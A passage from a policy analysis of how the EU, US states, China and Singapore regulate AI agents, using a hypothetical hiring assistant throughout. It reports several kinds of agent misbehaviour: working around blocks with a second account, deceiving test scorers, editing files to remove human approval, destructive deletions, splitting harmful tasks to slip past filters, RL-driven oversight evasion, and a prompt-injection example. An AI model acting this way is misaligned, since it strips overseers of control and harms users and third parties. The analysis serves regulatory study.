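Faroldi argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026) that better drafting cannot repair the Act's approach to risk. He says this approach assumes a stable intended purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity can be estimated. In his view, none of these assumptions holds for sufficiently general agents, because of the kind of system they are. Faroldi argues from concepts in a short policy brief and does not test any product, so it helps to try his argument on the shop owner's assistant.

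"Helping users" accurately describes the assistant's purpose, but Faroldi points out that it is too broad to base a risk assessment on, and that any purpose narrow enough for one would misdescribe the product. The maker can learn from paragraph 12 which class the assistant is in, but not how to assess the risks of a product whose purpose now includes hiring, lending, marking exams and every other use the maker failed to exclude.

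The argument is weaker on misuse. Faroldi is right that an agent can chain actions in ways its developer did not anticipate, so nobody could list every way the assistant might get around the block. But after the incidents of 2026, any developer can foresee the general danger that an agent may work around a restriction when it should stop. The Act has no obvious place for this danger. An owner who asks a hiring assistant to find a worker is using it as intended, so the owner has not misused it if it uses a second account. That is a risk of normal use, but the Act's risk-management duty covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and breaking a job site's rules may threaten none of these.

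Faroldi's third point is that an agent can change the odds of harm as it works, because each email it sends or file it alters changes the situation in which it takes the next step. Once the assistant has opened a second account, for example, the shop is more likely to be permanently banned and to lose messages from people who had already applied. A human recruiter's actions can also change the odds of harm, but employers can still judge which recruiters are risky. They rely on a track record in similar conditions, which a new agent with new tools does not have.

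Nannini and colleagues consider the Act workable for many agents if providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the kind of actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. In their survey of common agents, personal assistants that handle mail and travel mainly trigger transparency and data protection rules, while recruitment agents are subject to the full set of high-risk duties. The shop owner's assistant starts the errand as a personal assistant but has become a recruitment agent by the time it ranks applicants.

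An inventory for the hiring example would list who is involved in each step: the job site and its staff for the account, the applicants for the ranking, and the worker and the bank for the wages. It would include the steps that Annex III leaves out and show the provider which other laws might apply to them, such as those on payments. It would also show that the ranking is what makes the assistant high-risk, so a provider that did not want the duties could remove that function.

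The method depends on the provider knowing what the agent can do. For an assistant restricted to one mailbox, one job site and one payroll service, the inventory might take a few pages. For an assistant with a web browser, the entry under "external actions" would have to cover anything a person can do on a website, and the entry under "affected persons" would be just as broad. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace.

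This brings Nannini and colleagues closer to Faroldi than their starting points suggest. Both hold that the Act's ordinary procedure does not work for the most open-ended agents. Faroldi concludes that the law needs other tools, while Nannini and colleagues read the Act as barring providers from putting such agents on the EU market for high-risk uses. Which response is better depends partly on how much people would lose if these agents had to stay narrow, which neither paper tries to measure.

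Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it is released and that its risks then stay fairly stable. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change while the software stays the same. In February, the shop owner's assistant can only write letters. If the owner connects it to the payroll service in March, it can lose the shop money, but this doesn't prompt a new classification because its intended purpose hasn't changed.

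Some of the Act's provisions apply after a system's release. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, and an ordinary system can be reclassified if a customer puts it to a high-risk use. These provisions weaken the criticism that the Act treats systems as fixed, but they help less when an agent is connected to a payroll service. The duty to manage risks throughout a system's life applies only to systems already classified as high-risk, and connecting a payroll service is not a high-risk use.

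### Faroldi's two remedies

For agents in closed environments, Faroldi would keep risk assessment but change what it measures. One option is to measure the expected gap between what an ideal agent would achieve and what the real one does. The other is to set rules the agent must not break, estimate how likely it is to break each one during a task, and add up the estimates.

To illustrate the second option with invented figures, suppose testers run the hiring errand 1,000 times in a simulation. In 40 runs the assistant opens a forbidden second account, in 10 it rejects an applicant before the owner has seen the list, and in two it pays the wrong person. If the testers give these violations severities of 1, 5 and 20, and multiply each severity by how often the violation occurs, the total score is 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.002 × 20, or 0.13. The payment error adds as much to the score as the second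 accounts, even though they are 20 times more common. A regulator could set a maximum score, or a separate maximum for each rule, without deciding whether the product belongs to recruitment or finance.

Such a score means little unless the simulation resembles the environment where the agent will work. Faroldi accepts this and limits the method to cases such as a coding agent in a sealed test environment. Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which could make their scores misleadingly good. In the security tests of July 2026, many agents looked for ways to satisfy or deceive whoever was scoring them.

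For general agents, Faroldi proposes that the law address duties to the agent directly, much as it does with people, and that developers design agents to treat those duties as reasons for action. He thinks sufficiently general agents can respond to reasons if developers build them properly. Much of his argument depends on that condition, and the evidence from current agents is discouraging. The reruns of the AI Security Institute's test showed that a model able to state a norm can still break it. Faroldi also asks the EU's AI Office to commission an independent study of whether the Act's risk-management duties can work for agents now on sale. This more modest proposal looks easier to defend.

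### What the label requires, and from when

Besides the conformity assessment, documentation and oversight, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use, register it in the EU database before selling it, and report serious incidents. Because ranking applicants is an Annex III use, these duties would apply to the shop owner's assistant from 2 December 2027, eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products.

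Systems released before a cut-off date are also exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear how this applies to an assistant whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months. The product keeps its name and manual but may behave quite differently after each replacement.

Providers also lack most of the technical standards meant to show them how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The standard on accuracy and robustness, the duty that is hardest to apply to agents, was still in preparation.

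Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. A tester can, at least in principle, check a credit-scoring model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later repaid. Gardhouse and colleagues object that many agents' tasks have no standard of correctness against which to measure accuracy. Their example is an agent that distributes limited housing assistance and must weigh efficiency against fairness and local priorities. They add that the consistency requirement does not avoid this problem, because in practice testers measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

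The hiring example has the same problem. The owner can eventually judge whether the new worker is any good, but will never find out how the rejected applicants would have done. If the new worker is excellent, the errand has succeeded by any measure of its result, even if the assistant opened a forbidden second account to complete it.

A provider could reply that Article 15 does not call for a single number. The provider could report how often the assistant double-books an interview, gets an applicant's qualifications wrong or pays the wrong amount. Each of these tasks has a right answer, and a buyer would want to know the error rates. But these rates don't measure whether the assistant stops when it is blocked, which is a matter of conduct rather than accuracy.

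Even good measurements of an agent's performance in one workplace may not hold in another. When Anthropic repeated its shop experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, results in its own offices improved substantially, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. The same system then ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

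Robustness, meaning stable behaviour when conditions change, is closer to what a buyer of an agent needs to know. Article 15 calls for resilience to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues think this could extend to failures among interacting agents. But the article's remedies are backup systems and fail-safe plans, which suit a component that breaks down. Every part of the shop owner's assistant was working as designed when the job site blocked its account.

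## Why is it hard to classify an agent by the damage it could do?

A regulator could classify the shop owner's assistant by how much damage it could do, whatever its purpose. Safety authorities in many countries classify dams this way, by what a breach would do to people and property downstream. The method works because engineers know where the water would go. To classify an agent this way, an assessor needs a list of the harms it could cause, an estimate of each one's severity and likelihood, and a boundary around what the agent can reach.

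An assistant that only drafted job adverts would be easy to assess. It might write a discriminatory advert or state the wrong wage, and the owner could notice either mistake before posting the advert. The assistant in the hiring example also has a mailbox, a payment card and access to the web, which makes every part of the assessment harder.

### Harms that come from combinations

An assessor would probably check each of the errand's seven steps separately, and could miss harm that comes from combining them. Reading the owner's email looks harmless, and so does answering applicants' questions honestly. But if the mailbox shows that the last worker left because of an illness, and an applicant asks why the job is vacant, an honest answer would reveal the worker's illness to a stranger.

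The order of steps can matter too. Suppose the assistant makes an offer, takes down the advert and rejects everyone else, and the chosen applicant then turns the job down. The owner would have taken all of these steps eventually, but because the assistant didn't wait for the applicant to accept, the shop has lost its other candidates. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents on long computer tasks, includes overlooked and misordered dependencies among the risks that arise without an attacker, from ordinary users' unclear or mistaken instructions.

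Severity often depends on facts the assessor cannot know, since the same rejection may do one applicant no harm and cause another to lose a work visa. The length of a run is also a poor guide to severity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent.

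The boundary can also move when something blocks the agent. Suppose the assessor assumed that the assistant would use one job site, which stores applicants' documents securely. When that site blocks its account, the assistant switches to a classified-ads site and asks applicants to email copies of their identity papers. The assessor's list of harms did not include identity theft, and the second site was outside the boundary the assessor had drawn.

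*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an obstacle had a similar effect. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

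### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step has an independent 1% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 39% for 50 steps and about 87% for 200. To reduce the chance to 1% over 200 steps, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about one in 20,000 steps, and confirming a rate that low would take tests of many thousands of steps.

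The assessor may not know how many steps a task will take, because agents can lengthen their own tasks. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 steps into one of 80. If each step has a 1% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error rises from 18% to 55%.

Some tasks are harder than others, so real errors are not independent and these figures are only a first approximation. If half of all errands carried no risk and the other half carried a 2% risk at each step, the average risk per step would still be 1%, but only about 49% of 200-step errands would include a harmful error.

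An error also makes another error more likely at the next step. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science, and found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. If a step after a correct one fails 1% of the time, a step after a wrong one would fail 11% to 14% of the time. This higher rate doesn't change the chance of a run with no errors, because it applies only after a step has gone wrong.

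In the same study, agents recovered and solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, but never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of them. Coding agents recovered more often because they got plenty of feedback from their environment. A recruitment assistant gets much less, since no error message appears when it rejects the best applicant. Recovery here means only that the agent eventually solved the task, which would not restore a deleted experiment.

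Other studies suggest that mistakes start early and stay hidden. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model analysed the runs, and because the sample includes only failures, the figures don't measure how often agents correct themselves. According to *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), high-level mistakes in workflows of more than 60 steps spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. The shop owner's assistant pays the wages as its last step, so if it misread the agreed wage in an early email, the owner might find out only after the money had gone.

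### Single requests and sequences

Many safety tests judge a model's answer to a single request. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of requests and judged what the agents had done to a set of office files. The benchmark has 157 scenarios of up to 20 turns each. The agent works in a sealed workspace where it can only list, read and write files. A simulated colleague begins by asking for ordinary edits and, in most scenarios, later asks for a dangerous one. In one example, the agent updates a testing threshold in a file that governs the release of AI models, and the colleague then asks it to remove the requirement for human approval from the same file. Whatever the agent tells the colleague, it fails only if the file ends up in an unsafe state that the researchers defined beforehand. Another 22 scenarios contain no dangerous request, which helps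 to show whether a model is being careful or just refusing to work.

Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases, ranging from 20.5% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The average was 93.3% in scenarios about loss of control, where the edit typically weakens human oversight of an AI system. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 23.1% of all cases but in every loss-of-control scenario, so a regulator that classed models by their overall score would have missed its worst weakness. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that models may not detect the danger in these edits because they look like routine administration.

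The benchmark has limits. The researchers ran each of the 157 scenarios once per model, so chance may have affected individual scores. The loss-of-control average rests on few scenarios, because only 30 cover the EU Code of Practice and these are divided among three kinds of risk. The workspace had no browser, email or payment service. Dangerous requests succeeded more often after several harmless ones than on the first turn, but the scenarios also differed in content, so gradual escalation may not explain the whole difference.

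In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave agents the same 253 harmful tasks whole and in parts. Six of the seven models refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks, but refused at least one part of only 6% to 17% of the divided tasks. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 43% to 68% of the divided ones. Three safety filters that checked the parts one at a time classified about 97% of them as harmless.

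The researchers cleared the agent's memory between parts, so it could not recognise the plan from earlier requests. Outside services are similarly limited, since a payroll company sees only the payroll part of an errand. But memory alone would not solve the problem, because the agents in *Boiling the Frog* kept their full history and still made many of the unsafe changes.

*APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, found a much narrower effect. At levels 2 to 4 of the test, spreading an attack over several turns raised unauthorised transfers in one category from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183. It made little difference in the other categories. Attackers who claimed false authority, for example, succeeded 5 times in 18,885 single requests and 13 times in 17,666 longer exchanges. A regulator would therefore need tests of sequences for each kind of harm, because it could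 not scale up a model's score on single requests by a standard factor.

### Damage-based rules for models

The main damage-based rules now in place apply to the general-purpose models that agents run on, and they use training computation as a rough measure of how dangerous a model could be. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the EU AI Act places a model in its systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capability or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. The Commission's guidance on agents adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation.

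This gives the Commission a way to take agents into account, but the class is still assigned to the model. The company that builds the agent often adds the tools later. One company could build an assistant that can only draft letters, and another could use the same model to build one with a payment card, but the model's class would be the same for both. Bisconti and colleagues argue that safety depends on the model, the software around it and the environment together. For instance, a model cannot damage a file that it cannot write to.

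Providers of systemic-risk models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. The Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would fit under hacking and probably loss of control, but a wage paid into the wrong account would fit none of them.

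Faroldi credits the Code with recognising how agents cause harm. It lists capabilities such as evading human oversight and planning over long periods, as well as a tendency to "lawlessness", meaning action without reasonable regard to legal duties. He objects that its remedies, such as filtering inputs and outputs or training a model to refuse certain requests, suit systems that answer a prompt and stop, whereas an agent can cause harm through a series of individually harmless actions. The results of Kothamasu and colleagues support his point about filters. His criticism is less fair to the Code's assessment rules. As the European Commission points out, these cover a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

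### Catastrophe thresholds in California and New York

Two American states define the damage they are concerned about in numbers. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

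- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes an earlier version that set the threshold at 100 people or at least $1 billion. That version covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million overall, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A 2026 amendment replaced both the threshold and the spending test, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE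 Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Same |
| Property | More than $1 billion in damage or loss | Same |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
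| Academic research | No exemption in the definitions | Exempt at accredited colleges and universities in the state |

Both states use computing power and revenue to decide which companies their laws cover. The damage threshold only defines which risks covered developers should look for. A small company that used relatively little computing power to train a model, then gave it access to a thousand firms' bank accounts, would be outside both laws. The model could also fall below the computing threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, which is a tenth of the American figure, although the Commission could still designate it.

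These laws have an advantage over rules that begin when a product goes on sale, because they can apply to agents before release. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that it gets around oversight. The definition of a frontier model includes unreleased models, so the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack could be covered if it met the computing threshold. The laws' list of conduct includes both unsupervised hacking and evasion of a developer's control. However, the law would treat such conduct as a catastrophic risk only if the developer concluded that it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

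### Harms that fall in between

Suppose a faulty update causes an assistant to send a $300 weekly wage payment to the wrong account at each of the two million small businesses that use it. The total loss is $600 million, which is below the American threshold. With four million businesses the loss would be $1.2 billion, but the error still might not count, because four million separate payments may not be "a single incident" and an honest mistake is normally not theft. The model also hasn't helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control. Annex III doesn't cover misdirected wages either.

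The EU's definition of systemic risk comes closer. As quoted by Faroldi, it includes a significant impact on the EU market due to a model's "reach", which could cover millions of small losses. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and an assistant doesn't need those to send money to the wrong account. Payment or consumer law may help each business recover its $300, but it would not have put the assistant in a stricter class before the update went out.

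Losses like these are also hard to notice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, gives gradual financial loss as an example of harm that may be delayed and difficult to attribute. Each shop owner sees one wrong payment and may blame a typing error. Some harms in this gap have no obvious victim. If 100,000 assistants each opened a second account on a job site, no single one would do much damage, but together they could make the site's identity checks useless.

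Lawmakers could try to close the gap by adding up losses across all users and setting a much lower threshold, such as $1 million a year. This would cover the wage error, but also almost any popular product, because total losses grow with the number of users. A calendar program that made a few people in every thousand miss a paid appointment might qualify. Dividing by the number of users would avoid this, but the $300 error would look trivial again. The rule would have to account for both how many people lose money and how much each can afford to lose, which is harder to write into a statute than a single figure.

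### Limiting what the agent can reach

When an operator limits what an agent can access, an assessor may not need to predict everything the agent might do. For example, if the shop owner gives the assistant a prepaid card with $500 on it, no chain of errors can take more than $500 from that card, so the assessor doesn't have to estimate the chance of each error.

This works best when the operator can measure the harm and controls something it has to pass through, as with money on a card. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. In the worst scenarios of *Boiling the Frog*, agents could edit the files containing the approval rules, and did. Bisconti and colleagues recommend keeping such rules outside the agent's reach and enforcing them with separate software or a person's authorisation. They think fairly standard controls of this kind would prevent many of the failures they saw.

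Restrictions can also make an agent much less useful. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex in a different software setup, unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the agent rarely made the harmless changes either. A regulator that looked only at unsafe changes would have rewarded a product that hardly did its job. The shop owner would face a similar choice, since removing the assistant's browser would stop it from opening a second account but also from posting the advert.

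Limiting how much each agent can spend doesn't rule out large total losses. Four million assistants with $500 each could still lose $2 billion if the same fault affected them all, so the company that runs them would need a way to stop them all at once. A spending limit also wouldn't prevent the many harms in the hiring example that involve no money, such as the assistant telling an applicant about the last worker's illness.

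## Can rules attach to an agent's actions and permissions instead?

A prepaid card limits the shop owner's assistant to the same balance whether it is hiring a worker or ordering flour. Governments could similarly write rules for what an agent may do and who must agree first, whatever sector it works in. One rule might forbid any agent to pay a new recipient without its user's approval. It would apply to the wages in the hiring example, which neither Annex III nor the American catastrophe thresholds cover.

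Rules can limit an agent's permissions before a task and its actions during it. Permissions determine which tools, data and services the agent can use. Action rules apply to each tool call the model produces. The orchestration layer checks the call against a list, then carries it out, refuses it, or holds it until a person responds.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, already works like this, according to a case study in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). CodeBuddy reads files without asking by default, but it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. If a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write a file, the software can ask for approval again.

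### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, Item 6 separates decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides alone and the final say over those decisions. The agent must stay within its authorisation.

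The Opinions don't assign any particular decision to any of these classes. Geopolitechs lists questions this leaves for product makers, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or submit government forms by itself. Item 6 also doesn't specify how precise an authorisation must be. If the shop owner could tick a box marked "do whatever the task requires", the assistant would rarely have to ask again.

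China also still applies stricter rules in some sectors than in others. Under item 11, the internet regulator and the relevant sector's regulator decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and key industries. In those areas, they can require companies to file details of their agents with the authorities, have the agents tested, and recall faulty ones. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

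Item 6 concerns what an agent may do for its user, while item 11 concerns how closely the state supervises the agent's maker. Item 11 doesn't mention recruitment by private employers, so the shop owner's assistant would probably count as office software and get lighter supervision, even though it ranks applicants and pays wages. If a clinic used the same assistant to sort patients, the assistant's maker would again have to work out which tier applied.

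### Are the Opinions binding?

Commentators describe the document's legal status differently. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, lists it among three regulatory developments in July 2026 that she sees as a move towards more detailed rules. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls it a set of high-level opinions, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it implementation guidelines.

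Trivium China's and Xinhua's descriptions fit the text better. It has no start date or penalties, and many of its items tell officials to study, explore or encourage something. Item 5 calls for faster research into policies and regulations on agents, which suggests its drafters expected binding rules to come later. In an official briefing, translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the internet regulator presented the document as a way to carry out the national "AI+" policy, which sets a target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027.

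The July date may come from separate rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised chatbot features as that date approached.

The Opinions are a policy document, and no authority can fine a company on the basis of item 6 alone. They still carry weight because the agencies that issued them supervise the industry and can act under existing laws. In November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary convention on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). A research institute under the industry ministry led the effort. Item 13 had encouraged companies to write such rules for themselves.

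### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore launched its governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, published version 1.5 in May and updated it again in June. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

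IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. A coding agent that can read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change files or go online, has considerable autonomy and a small action space. An agent that can browse the web and edit files, but needs approval at every step, has little autonomy and a large action space.

The framework then separates how much harm an agent could do from how likely the harm is. Potential harm depends on the field of use, access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether the agent can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its changes. Likelihood depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted material, and how well the organisation can see into a third-party agent.

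Dayos, a company that automates business software, used a shorter version of this assessment for its own IT support. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the employee who made the request confirms the result. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to fix anything. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer checks a sample of the automated cases every two weeks.

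This is a practical way to limit an agent, but the case study gives no error rates, so it can't show whether the boundaries are in the right places. IMDA also provides no formula for weighing its factors, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent. That is acceptable in voluntary guidance but would cause disputes under a law with fines.

### The hiring example under both schemes

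Neither government has classified the seven steps of the hiring example. The table applies item 6 of the Opinions and Singapore's factors to them, assuming that the owner's only instruction was to find and hire a part-time worker.

| Step | China | Singapore | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read email and calendar | Needs authorisation, which the owner gives by connecting the accounts | No approval for each reading, but access only to what the task needs | Mostly |
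| 2. Open an account | Needs authorisation | Approval, because the site's terms may bind the shop | Yes |
| 3. Write and post the advert | Agent alone, within the instruction to hire | Low risk, because the owner can take it down, though a check is sensible | Mostly |
| 4. Answer applicants and propose times | Agent alone, within the instruction | Approval for messages to outsiders; none for moving an interview | No |
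| 5. Rank applicants | Agent alone, with the final choice left to the owner | A person reviews the shortlist, because hiring has serious effects | No |
| 6. Look for a way round the block | Outside the authorisation, so the agent must ask | Unusual behaviour, so the agent must ask | Yes |
| 7. Sign up for payroll and pay wages | Needs authorisation | Approval, or a payment ceiling agreed beforehand | Yes |

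Both schemes cover the sixth and seventh steps, which Annex III leaves out. They differ on the fourth and fifth because item 6 is based on the user's authority, while Singapore's factors are based on the possible consequences. The shop owner may be happy to let the assistant rank everyone unaided, but an applicant who misses out on a job because of a biased ranking never agreed to that. IMDA lists biased hiring decisions among the harms that agents can cause. Item 5 of the Opinions warns against harmful values and algorithmic exploitation, but item 6 gives only users the right to know and the final say.

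Singapore's approach is stricter on this point and creates more work for the owner. IMDA gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action that can require approval. If 40 people apply and each gets three messages, the owner could face 120 approval requests, most of them about interview times.

### The rule of two

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends a simpler test for dangerous combinations of permissions. It appears in AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) as the "rule of 2", an idea from browser security that several authors have adapted to agents. As the law firm Freshfields summarises it, an agent without human oversight should never combine all three of the following:

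- it processes input that nobody has verified as safe;
- it can access sensitive information;
- it can act on its own.

A stranger could hide an instruction in an email, such as to forward the user's bank statements. An agent that can read the email, open the statements and send messages could carry out that instruction. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the attack.

The shop owner's assistant has all three, since it reads applicants' emails, can search the owner's mailbox and sends replies. The owner could approve every reply, or give the assistant a separate mailbox with no private correspondence. But the separate mailbox would not fully satisfy the rule, because the applications themselves contain personal data. An agent that screens strangers' CVs and replies to them can hardly meet the rule without a person supervising its actions.

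The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity and a starting point for further analysis. The rule wouldn't catch the sixth step, because the assistant can open a second account without an attacker telling it to. It also treats a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment alike, since both are actions.

### Levels of autonomy

Agents can also be graded by the role left to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles. An operator directs the agent and makes the decisions, a collaborator shares the planning and the work with it, and a consultant gives advice when the agent asks. An approver is needed only for risky or blocked steps, and an observer can only watch the agent or stop it.

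Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can give a very capable model little autonomy. They suggest certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. IMDA cites their paper and uses a similar scale with four arrangements.

A regulator would learn little about the shop owner's assistant from a single level for the whole product, because the owner might be an observer when the assistant arranges interviews and an approver when it pays wages. A single level also leaves out what an agent can access. An agent that runs unattended but can only read a public calendar is safer than one that asks before most payments but can access every account the shop holds. Grading each type of action, together with the tools it uses, would avoid both problems.

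### What Article 14 requires

All these schemes rely on people to approve or supervise some of what an agent does. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to a degree that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for faults, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

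Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The closest it comes is for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that ranks applicants could therefore comply without asking permission for every email, as long as someone could follow its work and intervene.

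Intervention can come too late, for example after an applicant has already read a rejection. A stop button is useful only if somebody notices a reason to press it, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute took up to three days to notice one. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

Nannini and colleagues add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could teach an agent to evade oversight. If training rewarded finished tasks, and requests for approval made tasks less likely to finish, the agent would earn more reward by finding routes that avoided those requests. For example, if a rule required approval for the action "submit payment", the agent might instead store the card with a service that charges it automatically.

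Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them significantly. Rejecting a job applicant can count as one. To judge whether human intervention is effective, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends checking that the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, enough information and time, and freedom from pressure to agree. An employee who must clear 200 rejections in ten minutes would lack most of these.

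### Approval by habit

Studies of older warning systems show that people often click through warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct. But a clinician who sees many irrelevant alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

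Design can make a large difference. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed data from more than 25 million browser warnings. People continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. They continued past about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings. These studies concern doctors and web users, so their percentages don't carry over to agents. But the studies suggest that a law requiring "human approval" might achieve little if it doesn't address how often or how clearly the software requests approval.

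IMDA recommends that organisations measure how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. A very low rejection rate may mean people approve without reading, but it may also mean the agent rarely makes mistakes. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 200 requests, the chance that 100 requests contain no such mistake is 0.995^100, or about 61%, and even a perfect reviewer would then reject nothing. An auditor could learn more by inserting a few deliberate mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong person, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

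### Which approvals are worth keeping

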